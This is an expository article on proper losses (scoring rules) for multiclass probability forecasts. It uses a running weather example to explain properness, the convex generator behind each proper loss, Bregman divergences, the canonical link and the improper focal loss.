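# Proper losses for multiclass probability forecasts and the canonical link

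## Forecasting over several classes: probabilities, losses and raw scores

A probability forecast over several classes assigns a probability to each of K possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. Weather services issue such forecasts, economists ask for them to learn what people believe, and many machine-learning classifiers produce one for every input. A loss, which statisticians usually call a scoring rule, is a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. A loss is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty. The canonical link translates between probabilities and the unbounded numbers that models compute internally, and it comes from the slopes of a convex function associated with the proper loss. Calibration is how well forecasts match event frequencies. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, describe it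 as whether events forecast at 0.8 occur about 80% of the time.

### Three kinds of weather

Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, with true probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in that order. A forecaster announces q, another list of three non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For instance, the forecast q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) overstates the chance of sun. The mathematics is the same whether the true probabilities are what the forecaster privately believes, as in the study of subjective probability, or the frequencies of the classes among cases with the same input, as in machine learning.

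The set of all such lists is the probability simplex. It is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. With more classes it can't be drawn, but the algebra is the same. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one class, so (1, 0, 0) is certain sun. A point on an edge gives at least one class probability zero, and the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), gives all three classes equal probability. The example p lies inside the triangle, closest to the sun corner.

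The triangle is two-dimensional because the three probabilities sum to 1, so any two determine the third. For example, if sun has probability 0.5 and cloud 0.3, rain must have 0.2. In general, K−1 probabilities are enough to specify a forecast over K classes. The first K−1 probabilities are called the reduced coordinates, and class K, here rain, is the reference class. In reduced coordinates, the triangle's corners are (1, 0) for certain sun, (0, 1) for certain cloud and (0, 0) for certain rain.

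We change coordinates so that we can take partial derivatives, which measure what happens when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The three probabilities must sum to 1, so none of them can change alone. In reduced coordinates, sun can rise from 0.50 to 0.51 while cloud stays at 0.30, and rain drops to 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write the simplex with K−1 numbers from the start for categorical forecasts. The choice of reference class is arbitrary, since it changes how the formulas look but not the forecasts.

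### Loss and expected loss

Write ℓᵢ(q) for the penalty on forecast q when class i occurs. The Brier loss, or quadratic loss, is the squared distance between the forecast and the corner of the simplex that came true:

ℓᵢ(q) = (1 − qᵢ)² + the sum of qⱼ² over all other classes j.

The Brier score runs from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to 2, for one who was certain and wrong. The log loss is ℓᵢ(q) = −log qᵢ, with the natural logarithm. It depends only on the probability forecast for the class that occurred, and it has no upper limit because that probability can be zero.

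The expected loss weighs the possible penalties by the true probabilities:

L(p, q) = p₁ℓ₁(q) + p₂ℓ₂(q) + … + p_K ℓ_K(q).

For the weather example, the Brier loss of the truthful forecast and of the overconfident one are as follows.

| Forecast (sun, cloud, rain) | Loss if sunny | Loss if cloudy | Loss if rainy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
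| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.06 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.76 |

On sunny days, which are half of all days, the overconfident forecaster does much better, so a judge who looked at only one such day would pick the wrong forecaster. The truthful forecast has the lower expected loss, by 0.14. Its expected log loss is also lower, at about 1.03 compared with 1.26.

In practice nobody knows p, so people can't compute the expected loss directly. Instead they compute the average loss over many forecasts, which approaches the expected loss as cases accumulate. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives an example of ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, with an average loss of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave the same probability every time could have got 0.42 at best, by choosing 0.3 for rain. The average loss can also be used to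 fit models. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the general method, which is to choose the parameters that minimise the average loss on the data. With the log loss, this is maximum likelihood.

A classifier bases its forecast on an input x, such as this morning's pressure readings, and the true probabilities p vary with x. Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016) point out in *Composite Multiclass Losses* that the theory can still treat one p at a time, because a forecaster who is free to choose a separate q for every input minimises the total expected loss by minimising it at each input. Trained models lack that freedom, because changing the parameters to improve the forecast for one input also changes the forecasts for others. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, which matters for whether a particular trained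 model gives calibrated forecasts.

The literature uses two sign conventions. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward to maximise, whereas most recent work, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, treats it as a penalty. Reversing the sign converts one convention into the other, and convex functions in one become concave in the other. We use the penalty convention throughout, so lower scores are better.

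### Raw scores and softmax

Most models do not compute probabilities directly. A linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the products, so the total can be −4 or 30. The last layer of a neural network usually works the same way, with one total for each class. These unconstrained totals are the raw scores v, often called logits in machine learning. They are unrelated to scoring rules. With squared error, some people use the totals as probabilities without converting them. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, note that this often yields "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

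The usual remedy is a fixed map from raw scores to the simplex, and the most familiar one is softmax:

qᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(v_K)).

The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to 1. For example, the raw scores v = (0.92, 0.41, 0) have exponentials of about 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to about 5. Softmax therefore gives about (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the true weather probabilities.

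Adding the same constant to all the raw scores multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The scores (10.92, 10.41, 10) therefore give the same forecast as (0.92, 0.41, 0). As with the probabilities, one of the K numbers is redundant, so we can fix the raw score of the reference class at 0 and keep the other K−1. Each forecast in the interior of the simplex then corresponds to exactly one vector of raw scores. An invertible map from probabilities to raw scores is called a link, and its inverse, such as softmax, is called an inverse link.

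Applying an inverse link to the raw scores v, and then a proper loss to the resulting probabilities, gives a composite loss, which penalises v directly. Most classifiers are trained by minimising the composite loss that combines softmax with the log loss. There are other inverse links and other proper losses, and we can use convex functions to decide which to pair.

### Convex functions, gradients and tangent planes

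A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A bowl is the standard picture. In symbols, G is convex if

G((1 − λ)a + λb) ≤ (1 − λ)G(a) + λG(b)

for all points a and b and every λ between 0 and 1. It is strictly convex if equality holds only when a and b coincide, so that the bowl has no flat stretches.

The gradient of G at a point is the list of its slopes there, one for each coordinate. The tangent plane is the flat surface that touches the graph at that point and has those slopes. A convex function is never below its tangent planes, and most of the theory of proper losses depends on this fact.

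In the weather example, the convex function is the bowl G(p) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² − 1 over the triangle. It is 0 at the three corners and lowest, at −2/3, in the centre. In reduced coordinates, with p₃ = 1 − p₁ − p₂, its gradient is (2(p₁ − p₃), 2(p₂ − p₃)). At the overconfident forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the bowl has height −0.34 and gradient (1.4, 0). The true probability of sun is 0.3 lower than forecast, so the tangent plane drops by 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 between the forecast and the true probabilities. The change in cloud makes no difference because the slope in that direction is 0. At the true probabilities, the plane is therefore at −0.76 and the bowl is 0.14 higher, at −0.62. With the sign reversed, these heights are the expected Brier losses of the two forecasts in the table, and the gap is the extra expected loss from overconfidence. Every proper loss is related to a convex function in this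 way.

Some convex functions do not have a gradient everywhere. For example, |x| has no derivative at 0, where its graph has a corner, but any line through that corner with a slope between −1 and 1 stays on or below the graph. The slopes of such a supporting line or plane form a subgradient, which replaces the gradient wherever the gradient does not exist.

### Where the theory comes from

Forecasters gave probabilities well before anyone had a sound way to score them. In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border traces the practice to W. E. Cooke, who began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. E. B. Garriott objected from the United States that the public wanted forecasts "in unequivocal terms".

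Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wrote in 1950 that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century. One problem was that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather, and might then hedge by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier proposed the quadratic score to avoid this temptation. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him with showing that the score rewards a forecaster's most accurate estimate, but Border finds his argument hard to follow. Brier called it easy to show that a forecaster who must give the same forecast on every occasion scores best by announcing the observed frequencies of the classes. Replacing the frequencies with probabilities gives the statement that the Brier loss is proper.

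Brier also compared 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 0.8 or more, it rained half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, an early example of recalibration.

I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general concept, in 1956. As McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem, a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and wants a payment rule that draws out his actual beliefs. McCarthy's 1956 paper described all such rules using convex functions, but without a proof. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to generalise the result, and Border credits them with the full proof. In the same year, Leonard Savage published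 a study of how to elicit personal probabilities, with a representation of proper scoring rules that he called "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery later made that representation rigorous for any finite number of classes.

The link has a separate origin in regression. In 1972 John Nelder and Robert Wedderburn introduced generalised linear models, a family that includes ordinary and logistic regression. Each model computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and a link function relates that sum to the average outcome. For each outcome distribution in this framework, one link, called the canonical link, makes the algebra especially simple.

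Buja and colleagues combined the two lines of work for two classes. They used proper scoring rules as criteria for fitting models, paired them with link functions, and observed that the term "canonical" from generalised linear models applies, with the same meaning, to every proper scoring rule. One of their examples is boosting, which adds up many simple classifiers and minimises an exponential penalty on the resulting raw score F. They rewrote that penalty in terms of the probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−2F)) and showed that it is a proper loss combined with a link.

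Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, developed the theory of combining a proper loss with a link for two classes, and Williamson and colleagues extended it to any number of classes. They separate two roles of a loss on raw scores. The proper loss determines which probabilities are statistically best, and the link, which they call "essentially just a parametrisation", affects how easily a computer can find them.

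## What makes a loss proper

In terms of the expected loss L(p, q), a loss is proper if

L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q in the simplex.

The loss is strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p. Misreporting never lowers a forecaster's expected loss under a proper loss, and always raises it under a strictly proper one. The condition for properness must hold for every p, so one counterexample shows that a loss is improper.

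### Six losses and one day's weather

The table gives expected losses for the weather probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It compares the truthful forecast with a flatter one, a sharper one and one that gives sun probability 1.

| Loss | Truthful (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Flatter (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | Sharper (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Certain (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.030 | 1.050 | 1.122 | infinite |
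| Brier | 0.62 | 0.635 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Spherical | 0.384 | 0.396 | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| 0-1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Absolute | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Focal (γ = 2) | 0.470 | 0.454 | 0.698 | infinite |

For the log loss, the expected loss of a forecast q exceeds that of the truthful forecast p by −Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). The logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, so Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is 0 because p and q each sum to 1. The excess therefore can't be negative. It is zero only if qᵢ = pᵢ for every class, so the log loss is strictly proper.

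The Brier score is strictly proper because its expected value is L(p, p) plus the squared distance between q and p, which is zero only when q = p. For the sharper forecast, the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, which is the difference between the expected scores of 0.68 and 0.62. Some software divides the Brier score by K, which does not affect whether it is proper.

The spherical loss is ℓᵢ(q) = 1 − qᵢ/‖q‖, where ‖q‖ is the Euclidean length of the forecast vector. Its expected value under p is 1 − ‖p‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between p and q. This expectation is lowest when the two vectors point the same way, which happens within the simplex only when q = p. The spherical loss is therefore strictly proper too.

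The 0-1 loss is 0 if the class with the highest forecast probability occurs and 1 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 minus the true probability of the forecast's top class. Every forecast in the table gives sun the highest probability, so they all have an expected loss of 0.50. No forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, but countless others match it, so the 0-1 loss is proper but not strictly proper. If every class tied for first place counts as correct, however, the forecast (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) always has a loss of 0, which makes the loss improper. Picking one class from each tie avoids this.

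The absolute loss adds up the absolute errors instead of the squared errors used in the Brier score. When class i occurs it equals 2(1 − qᵢ), so its expected value is 2(1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ). This is linear in q, and putting all the probability on the most likely class minimises it. In the example, forecasting the true probabilities gives an expected loss of 1.24, while forecasting sun with certainty gives 1.00. At p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) every forecast has the same expected loss, so a test at that point alone would not show that the loss is improper.

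Few people train classifiers with the absolute loss. The focal loss, in contrast, is both improper and widely used, with applications in object detection, medical diagnosis and speech processing. It multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks when the forecast is already good:

ℓᵢ(q) = −(1 − qᵢ)^γ log qᵢ.

The focal loss with γ = 0 is the log loss. A larger γ reduces the influence of easy cases, which helps when one class vastly outnumbers the others. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. For the weather probabilities and γ = 2, the forecast with the lowest expected loss gives sun about 0.43 instead of 0.5 and rain about 0.25 instead of 0.2. Its expected loss is 0.451, compared with 0.470 for forecasting the true probabilities.

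In a two-class example from *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) consider 100 training cases that share the same input, 80 of them positive. A strictly proper loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.8, but the focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a forecast between 0.62 and 0.63. Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed that the forecast that minimizes the focal loss understates the probability of the top class whenever it gives that class more than 0.5, but overstates it when the top probability is low enough, which can happen with many classes.

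The forecast q that minimizes the expected focal loss still puts the classes in the right order, so it identifies the most likely class. It also determines p. At q, moving a tiny amount of probability from one class to another leaves the expected loss unchanged to first order, so the true probability of each class times the slope of its penalty must be the same for all classes. We can compute those slopes from q and solve for p.

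### The argument from decisions

The main argument for proper losses is that people usually use forecasts to make decisions. Suppose the organiser of a party must choose between the garden and a marquee. The garden costs 0 if the day is sunny, 2 if it is cloudy and 10 if it rains. The marquee costs 3, 3 and 4 respectively. The organiser believes the forecast and picks the option with the lower expected cost under it. The forecaster's loss is the actual cost of that choice.

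With true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the average loss is 2.6 for the garden and 3.2 for the marquee, so a truthful forecast leads the organiser to choose the garden. Under a gloomy forecast of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the expected loss is 4.6 for the garden and 3.4 for the marquee. The organiser then hires the marquee, and the forecaster's average loss under the true probabilities is 3.2. No forecast can bring this average below 2.6, because the truthful forecast already leads to the better option.

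Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, generalise the argument. For each forecast q, let a(q) be an act that minimises the expected loss when the probabilities are q, and let ℓᵢ(q) be the loss from a(q) when class i occurs. Then L(p, q) is the expected loss of a(q) under p. Since a(p) minimises the expected loss under p, L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q). Grünwald and Dawid conclude that this construction gives a proper loss for almost any decision problem. Conversely, every proper loss comes from the decision problem in which the act is to announce a forecast.

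Williamson and colleagues state the same step, in their Proposition 5, for losses on any kind of prediction. If the prediction ψ(p) minimises the expected loss under p, then assigning the loss ℓ(ψ(p)) to the forecast p gives a proper loss. The focal loss shows why this matters. When the true probability is 0.8, its best prediction is about 0.63, so it is a mistake to read its predictions directly as probabilities. If a user converts 0.63 back into 0.8, and other predictions in the same way, the focal loss becomes a proper loss on the converted forecasts. Komisarenko and Kull proved that this conversion is one-to-one, so training with the focal loss amounts to training with a proper loss and a fixed conversion on top.

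The argument assumes that a best act exists for every forecast and that the user has a fixed way of choosing among tied acts. The user must also take the forecast at face value. An organiser who knows that the forecaster exaggerates, and corrects for it, would make a worse decision when given a truthful report. The outcome must not depend on the act, which is reasonable for weather but not for a public forecast that a bank will fail. The user must also care about expected loss, so costs have to be in units that the user is willing to average.

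Even when all of this holds, the resulting loss is proper but often not strictly proper. The sharper forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) also leads to a garden party, so it has the same cost as the true probabilities. Strict properness matters when one forecast serves many users with different costs. Williamson and colleagues consider users who divide each class's probability by their own threshold for that class and pick the class with the largest result. They proved that a continuous loss is strictly proper exactly when, for every set of thresholds, each forecast that leads to a wrong pick has an expected loss above the minimum. This gives forecasters who don't know who will use their forecasts a reason to accept a strictly proper loss, but it doesn't determine which one.

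### Which proper loss?

Dawid notes in *The geometry of proper scoring rules* that multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which acts are best. The log loss and the Brier score differ by more than this, and they can rank the same forecasts differently. Suppose the day is sunny and two forecasters had announced (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), with sun listed first. The log loss depends only on the probability of sun, so the first forecaster has the lower loss, 0.51 against 0.54. The second has the lower Brier score, 0.26 against 0.32, because the first put 0.4 on a single wrong class.

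The Brier score and log loss can still disagree after averaging over outcomes. Suppose the true class probabilities are p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where the third class is rain. The forecasts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4, 0) have the same expected Brier score, 0.68. The first has an expected log loss of 1.122, but the second has an infinite expected log loss because it gives rain zero probability when the true probability is 0.2.

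All strictly proper losses have the same best forecast, the true class probabilities p, so a forecaster who knows p has no reason to care which one applies. Williamson and colleagues proved that a loss is proper exactly when, for every p, the expected loss never falls as the forecast moves away from p along a straight line. If p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), for example, every proper loss ranks (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) at least as high as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is further along the same line. But two proper losses can give opposite rankings of forecasts that err in different directions. Real models err in many directions, so the choice of loss can decide which model wins a comparison.

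José Bernardo's argument for the log loss assumes that the loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability qᵢ that the forecast gave to the class i that occurred. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), he wanted to justify choosing the experiment with the highest expected information. If a loss is strictly proper, local and smooth, it must have the form −A log qᵢ + Bᵢ, where A is a positive constant and Bᵢ depends only on the outcome.

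For three or more classes, the proof is short. If the local loss is fᵢ(qᵢ), the same reasoning as for the focal loss shows that the best forecast makes pᵢfᵢ′(qᵢ) equal for all classes. The best forecast is p itself, so pᵢfᵢ′(pᵢ) must be the same for every i. If probability moves between classes 2 and 3 while p₁ stays fixed, p₁f₁′(p₁) does not change, so p₂f₂′(p₂) must stay constant as p₂ varies. The only functions with this property have slope −A/t at t, so they are logarithms. The proof fails with two classes because the probability of one class fixes the other, which makes every loss local. For example, the two-class Brier score equals 2(1 − qᵢ)².

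How persuasive this is depends on locality. The argument for locality is that once the outcome is known, it doesn't matter how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that did not happen. A blog post on the theorem, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, describes locality as reasonable but harder to motivate than properness. Someone who would have prepared for cloud because of the forecast (0.6, 0.4, 0) might well care how the remaining 0.4 was divided.

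The economist Reinhard Selten argued for the quadratic score in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998). One of his axioms, neutrality, applies when two theories predict p and q. It requires the expected excess loss from announcing q when p is true to equal the excess from announcing p when q is true. Otherwise the scoring rule gives one theory an advantage before any evidence is in. The Brier score is neutral because its excess is a squared distance, which is the same in both directions. For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.6, 0.4, 0), it is 0.06 either way. The excess log loss is infinite if p is true and q is announced, but 0.22 if q is true and p is announced. Together with properness and two milder conditions, neutrality determines the quadratic score up to a change of scale and origin.

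Selten also objected that the log loss makes too much of small differences between small probabilities. This sensitivity causes practical problems too. In *RCProb* (2026), a study of extracting readable rules from collections of decision trees, some methods can assign a probability of zero to a class that then occurs, which would make the average loss infinite. The evaluation therefore raises any probability of the true class below 10⁻¹⁵ to that value before taking the logarithm. One such case then has a log loss of about 34.5. With a floor of 10⁻⁷ the loss would be about 16, so the average depends partly on the choice of floor. The study also reports the Brier score, which is bounded and needs no floor.

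Neither argument is decisive, because each depends on a condition that leads to its preferred loss and that a critic can reject. The infinite penalty of the log loss suits a user, such as a gambler who stakes everything, who would be ruined if an outcome the forecast had ruled out occurred. It overstates the damage for a user whose losses are bounded. The argument from decisions is a reason to choose the loss according to how errors would harm the people who rely on the forecast.

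### When the wrong top class scores better

Proper losses can also conflict with accuracy on individual cases. Suppose class 1 occurs. The forecast (0.45, 0.55, 0) puts class 2 first, and (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) puts class 1 first. Yet the first forecast has the lower, and so better, Brier score (0.605 against 0.614), and it also has the lower log loss. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) treats this as a defect in a measure for choosing between models. It calls a loss superior if every forecast with the right top class scores better than every forecast with a wrong one. Its method is to add a fixed penalty whenever the top class is wrong, equal to (K−1)/K for the Brier score and log K for the log loss. In the paper's experiments, models selected with the penalised scores had higher F1 scores,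 a measure of classification accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms.

One reply is that the wrong forecast in this example gives better information about class 1, assigning it a probability of 0.45 where the other assigns 0.36. Whether getting the top class right matters more than this information depends on the decision. For a user who only has to name a class, the relevant loss is the 0-1 loss, which the user can measure directly.

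No continuous loss over three or more classes can be both superior and strictly proper. A forecast with a tie for first place is the limit of both right and wrong forecasts. When one of the tied classes occurs, a continuous superior loss must therefore give the forecast a penalty on the boundary between the two groups, and this penalty is the same value m for all ties. Both (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) then receive the penalty m when class 1 or class 2 occurs. If the true probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0), the second forecast has the same expected loss as the true one, so the loss is not strictly proper. A strictly proper loss can be superior only if it has a jump, such as one created by a fixed penalty.

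Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, calculates how large the penalty must be. The Brier score can be as high as (K−1)/K when the top class is right, near the uniform forecast, and as low as 1/2 when it is wrong, near a tie between the true class and one other. The penalty must exceed the difference, (K−2)/(2K). For three classes that is 1/6, a quarter of the published 2/3. For the log loss the threshold is log(K/2). With two classes both thresholds are zero, and the conflict does not arise.

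The penalty is a multiple of the 0-1 loss. Adding a proper loss to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper loss, so the penalised scores remain strictly proper, provided that the tie rule credits a single class. If the rule credits every tied class, the uniform forecast is never penalised. Ahmadian calculates that when the true probabilities are p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the uniform forecast then has a better expected penalised Brier score than p once the penalty exceeds about 0.093.

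To test the penalties in practice, Ahmadian trained image classifiers with the log loss and used differently penalised scores only to choose which saved version of each model to keep. The table gives the averages for the Brier score on four difficult ten-class tasks with scarce data, mislabelled data or both. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over classes, and calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its top class and how often that class is right.

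| Penalty | Macro-F1 | Calibration error | Log loss on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.194 | 1.230 |
| 0.4 (the threshold) | 0.640 | 0.208 | 1.235 |
| 0.9 (as published in 2024) | 0.648 | 0.225 | 1.246 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

Each increase in the penalty slightly improved classification and made the probabilities worse. The gain in macro-F1 is uncertain. Over eight combinations of dataset and difficulty, macro-F1 was on average 0.0036 higher with the published penalty than with one just above the threshold, with a 95% interval from −0.0020 to 0.0092. On a separate task with 47 classes, larger penalties raised the calibration error from 0.014 to 0.019 and did not improve macro-F1.

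Choosing the saved version with the best macro-F1 did as well as using the heaviest penalties, at 0.7006 against 0.7001 over the five hardest tasks. A very large penalty amounts to counting errors, which a practitioner can do without changing the loss used to evaluate the probabilities.

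## The convex function behind every proper loss

Showing that the log loss, the Brier score and the spherical loss are strictly proper took a separate argument for each. One theorem covers all three and every other proper loss. Each loss is determined by the planes that touch the graph of a convex function on the simplex.

The convex function that generates a proper loss is the negative of its Bayes risk. The Bayes risk at p is the lowest expected loss that any forecast can attain when the true probabilities are p. For a proper loss, the truthful forecast attains this minimum, so the Bayes risk equals L(p, p) and the generator is G(p) = −L(p, p). The Bayes risk measures how hard the outcome is to forecast. For the log loss it is Shannon's entropy, so statisticians also call it generalised entropy.

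### The theorem and its proof

Let eᵢ be the i-th unit vector, with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. It is also the corner of the simplex where class i is certain. A dot between two vectors means the sum of the products of matching entries. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery gave to the theorem of McCarthy and Savage, a loss is proper exactly when there is a convex function G on the simplex such that

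ℓᵢ(q) = −G(q) − g(q)·(eᵢ − q)

for every forecast q and class i. Here g(q) is the gradient of G at q, or a subgradient if the gradient does not exist. The loss is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. The theorem assumes that all penalties are finite, except that ℓᵢ(q) may be infinite when qᵢ = 0.

The right-hand side is minus the height over corner i of the plane that touches the graph of G at q, so the heights of this one plane over the corners give all the penalties for the forecast q. At (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the Brier bowl has height −0.34 and slopes 1.4 and 0 in reduced coordinates. The plane's height is −0.34 + 1.4 × 0.2 = −0.06 over the sun corner and −0.34 − 1.4 × 0.8 = −1.46 over the other two. Reversing the signs gives the overconfident forecaster's losses of 0.06, 1.46 and 1.46. With two classes the bowl is a curve and the plane is a line, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*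 (2024) uses this picture to recover a score from the tangent line's height at probability 1.

To prove that the formula always gives a proper loss, average it over the classes with weights p. The average of eᵢ is p, so

L(p, q) = −G(q) − g(q)·(p − q).

L(p, q) is minus the height, at p, of the plane that touches G at q. A convex function is never below its tangent planes, so that height is at most G(p), and L(p, q) is at least −G(p). When q = p, the plane touches G at p, so L(p, p) = −G(p). So L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q), which is the definition of a proper loss.

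For the converse, start from any proper loss and define G(p) = −L(p, p). Since the truthful forecast has the lowest expected loss, G(p) is the largest value of −L(p, q) over all forecasts q. For a fixed q, the quantity −L(p, q) = −(p₁ℓ₁(q) + … + p_Kℓ_K(q)) is linear in p, so its graph is a plane. G is the upper envelope of all these planes, one for each q. An upper envelope of planes is convex, because the plane that is highest at a point between a and b is no higher than G at either end. The plane for forecast q meets G at p = q and is never above it elsewhere, so it is a supporting plane there, and its slopes are −ℓ₁(q), …, −ℓ_K(q). Taking these slopes as g(q) gives

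−G(q) − g(q)·(eᵢ − q) = L(q, q) + ℓᵢ(q) − L(q, q) = ℓᵢ(q),

which is the formula in the theorem.

Proving that the loss is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex takes one more step in each direction. Suppose G is strictly convex but L(p, q) = L(p, p) for some q ≠ p. The plane at q then touches G at both q and p. At their midpoint, the plane's height is the average of G(p) and G(q), and G is at least that high, which contradicts strict convexity. Conversely, if G is not strictly convex, it is linear on the segment between some two points a and b. A plane that touches G at a point m inside the segment must match G along all of it, so L(a, m) = L(a, a) and the loss is not strictly proper. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) proves the strict case by the same reasoning about linear segments.

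The log loss shows why the theorem has to allow infinite penalties. Its generator, the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ, is finite everywhere, but its slope falls to minus infinity at the boundary of the simplex. Gneiting and Raftery therefore allow a subgradient entry to be −∞ wherever the forecast probability is zero. Savage's theorem covered only finite losses. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) points out that a convex function that lacks a finite subgradient at some point cannot generate a finite loss.

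Adding the same constant to every entry of g(q) leaves the loss unchanged, because the entries of eᵢ − q sum to 0. We can therefore choose the constant so that g(q)·q = G(q), which simplifies the loss to ℓᵢ(q) = −gᵢ(q). McCarthy's version of the theorem uses this choice, which arises when G extends beyond the simplex so that scaling p by any positive factor scales G by the same factor. For example, take G(p) = ‖p‖ − (p₁ + … + p_K), where ‖p‖ is the length of the vector. Its slopes are pᵢ/‖p‖ − 1, and reversing their signs gives the spherical loss.

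### The cost of a wrong forecast

Subtracting L(p, p) from L(p, q) gives the expected excess loss of forecasting q when p is true:

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − g(q)·(p − q).

This is the Bregman divergence from p to q, which is the gap at p between G and the plane that touches it at q. For the Brier score, G(p) = Σ pᵢ² − 1 and gᵢ(q) = 2qᵢ, so

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ² − Σ qᵢ² − 2 Σ qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

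the same squared distance as before. For the log loss, gᵢ(q) = log qᵢ + 1. The 1 drops out because the differences pᵢ − qᵢ sum to 0, and the terms in qᵢ log qᵢ cancel, which leaves

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. For the weather probabilities and the overconfident forecast, it is about 0.233.

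Adding a fixed amount kᵢ to the penalty whenever class i occurs changes the generator by a linear function but, as Dawid notes in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, leaves the divergence the same. Williamson and colleagues call a loss fair if a certain and correct forecast has zero loss, so that G is 0 at every corner. Every proper loss is a fair proper loss plus a constant for each class.

The convexity of G also means that more information can't raise the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve. Suppose the weather probabilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) on half of all days and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) on the other half. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of day apart has expected Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.58, or 0.38 on average. One who can't tell them apart does best by announcing the average probabilities, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and has an expected score of 0.62. The gap between 0.38 and 0.62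 underlies the later division of a loss into calibration and refinement.

### Generators of the common losses

The theorem also lets us construct a proper loss from any convex function on the simplex by substituting the function and its gradient into the formula. The table shows four examples. All sums run over the classes j, and the last column gives the Bayes risk at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Loss | Generator G(p) | Penalty ℓᵢ(q) | Excess loss D(p, q) | Bayes risk |
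|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Σ pⱼ log pⱼ | −log qᵢ | Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) | 1.030 |
| Brier | Σ pⱼ² − 1 | 1 − 2qᵢ + Σ qⱼ² | Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² | 0.620 |
| Spherical | ‖p‖ − 1 | 1 − qᵢ/‖q‖ | ‖p‖ − p·q/‖q‖ | 0.384 |
| Tsallis, α > 0, α ≠ 1 | (Σ pⱼ^α − 1)/(α − 1) | (1 − αqᵢ^(α−1))/(α − 1) + Σ qⱼ^α | (Σ pⱼ^α − α Σ pⱼqⱼ^(α−1))/(α − 1) + Σ qⱼ^α | 0.785 at α = 1.5 |

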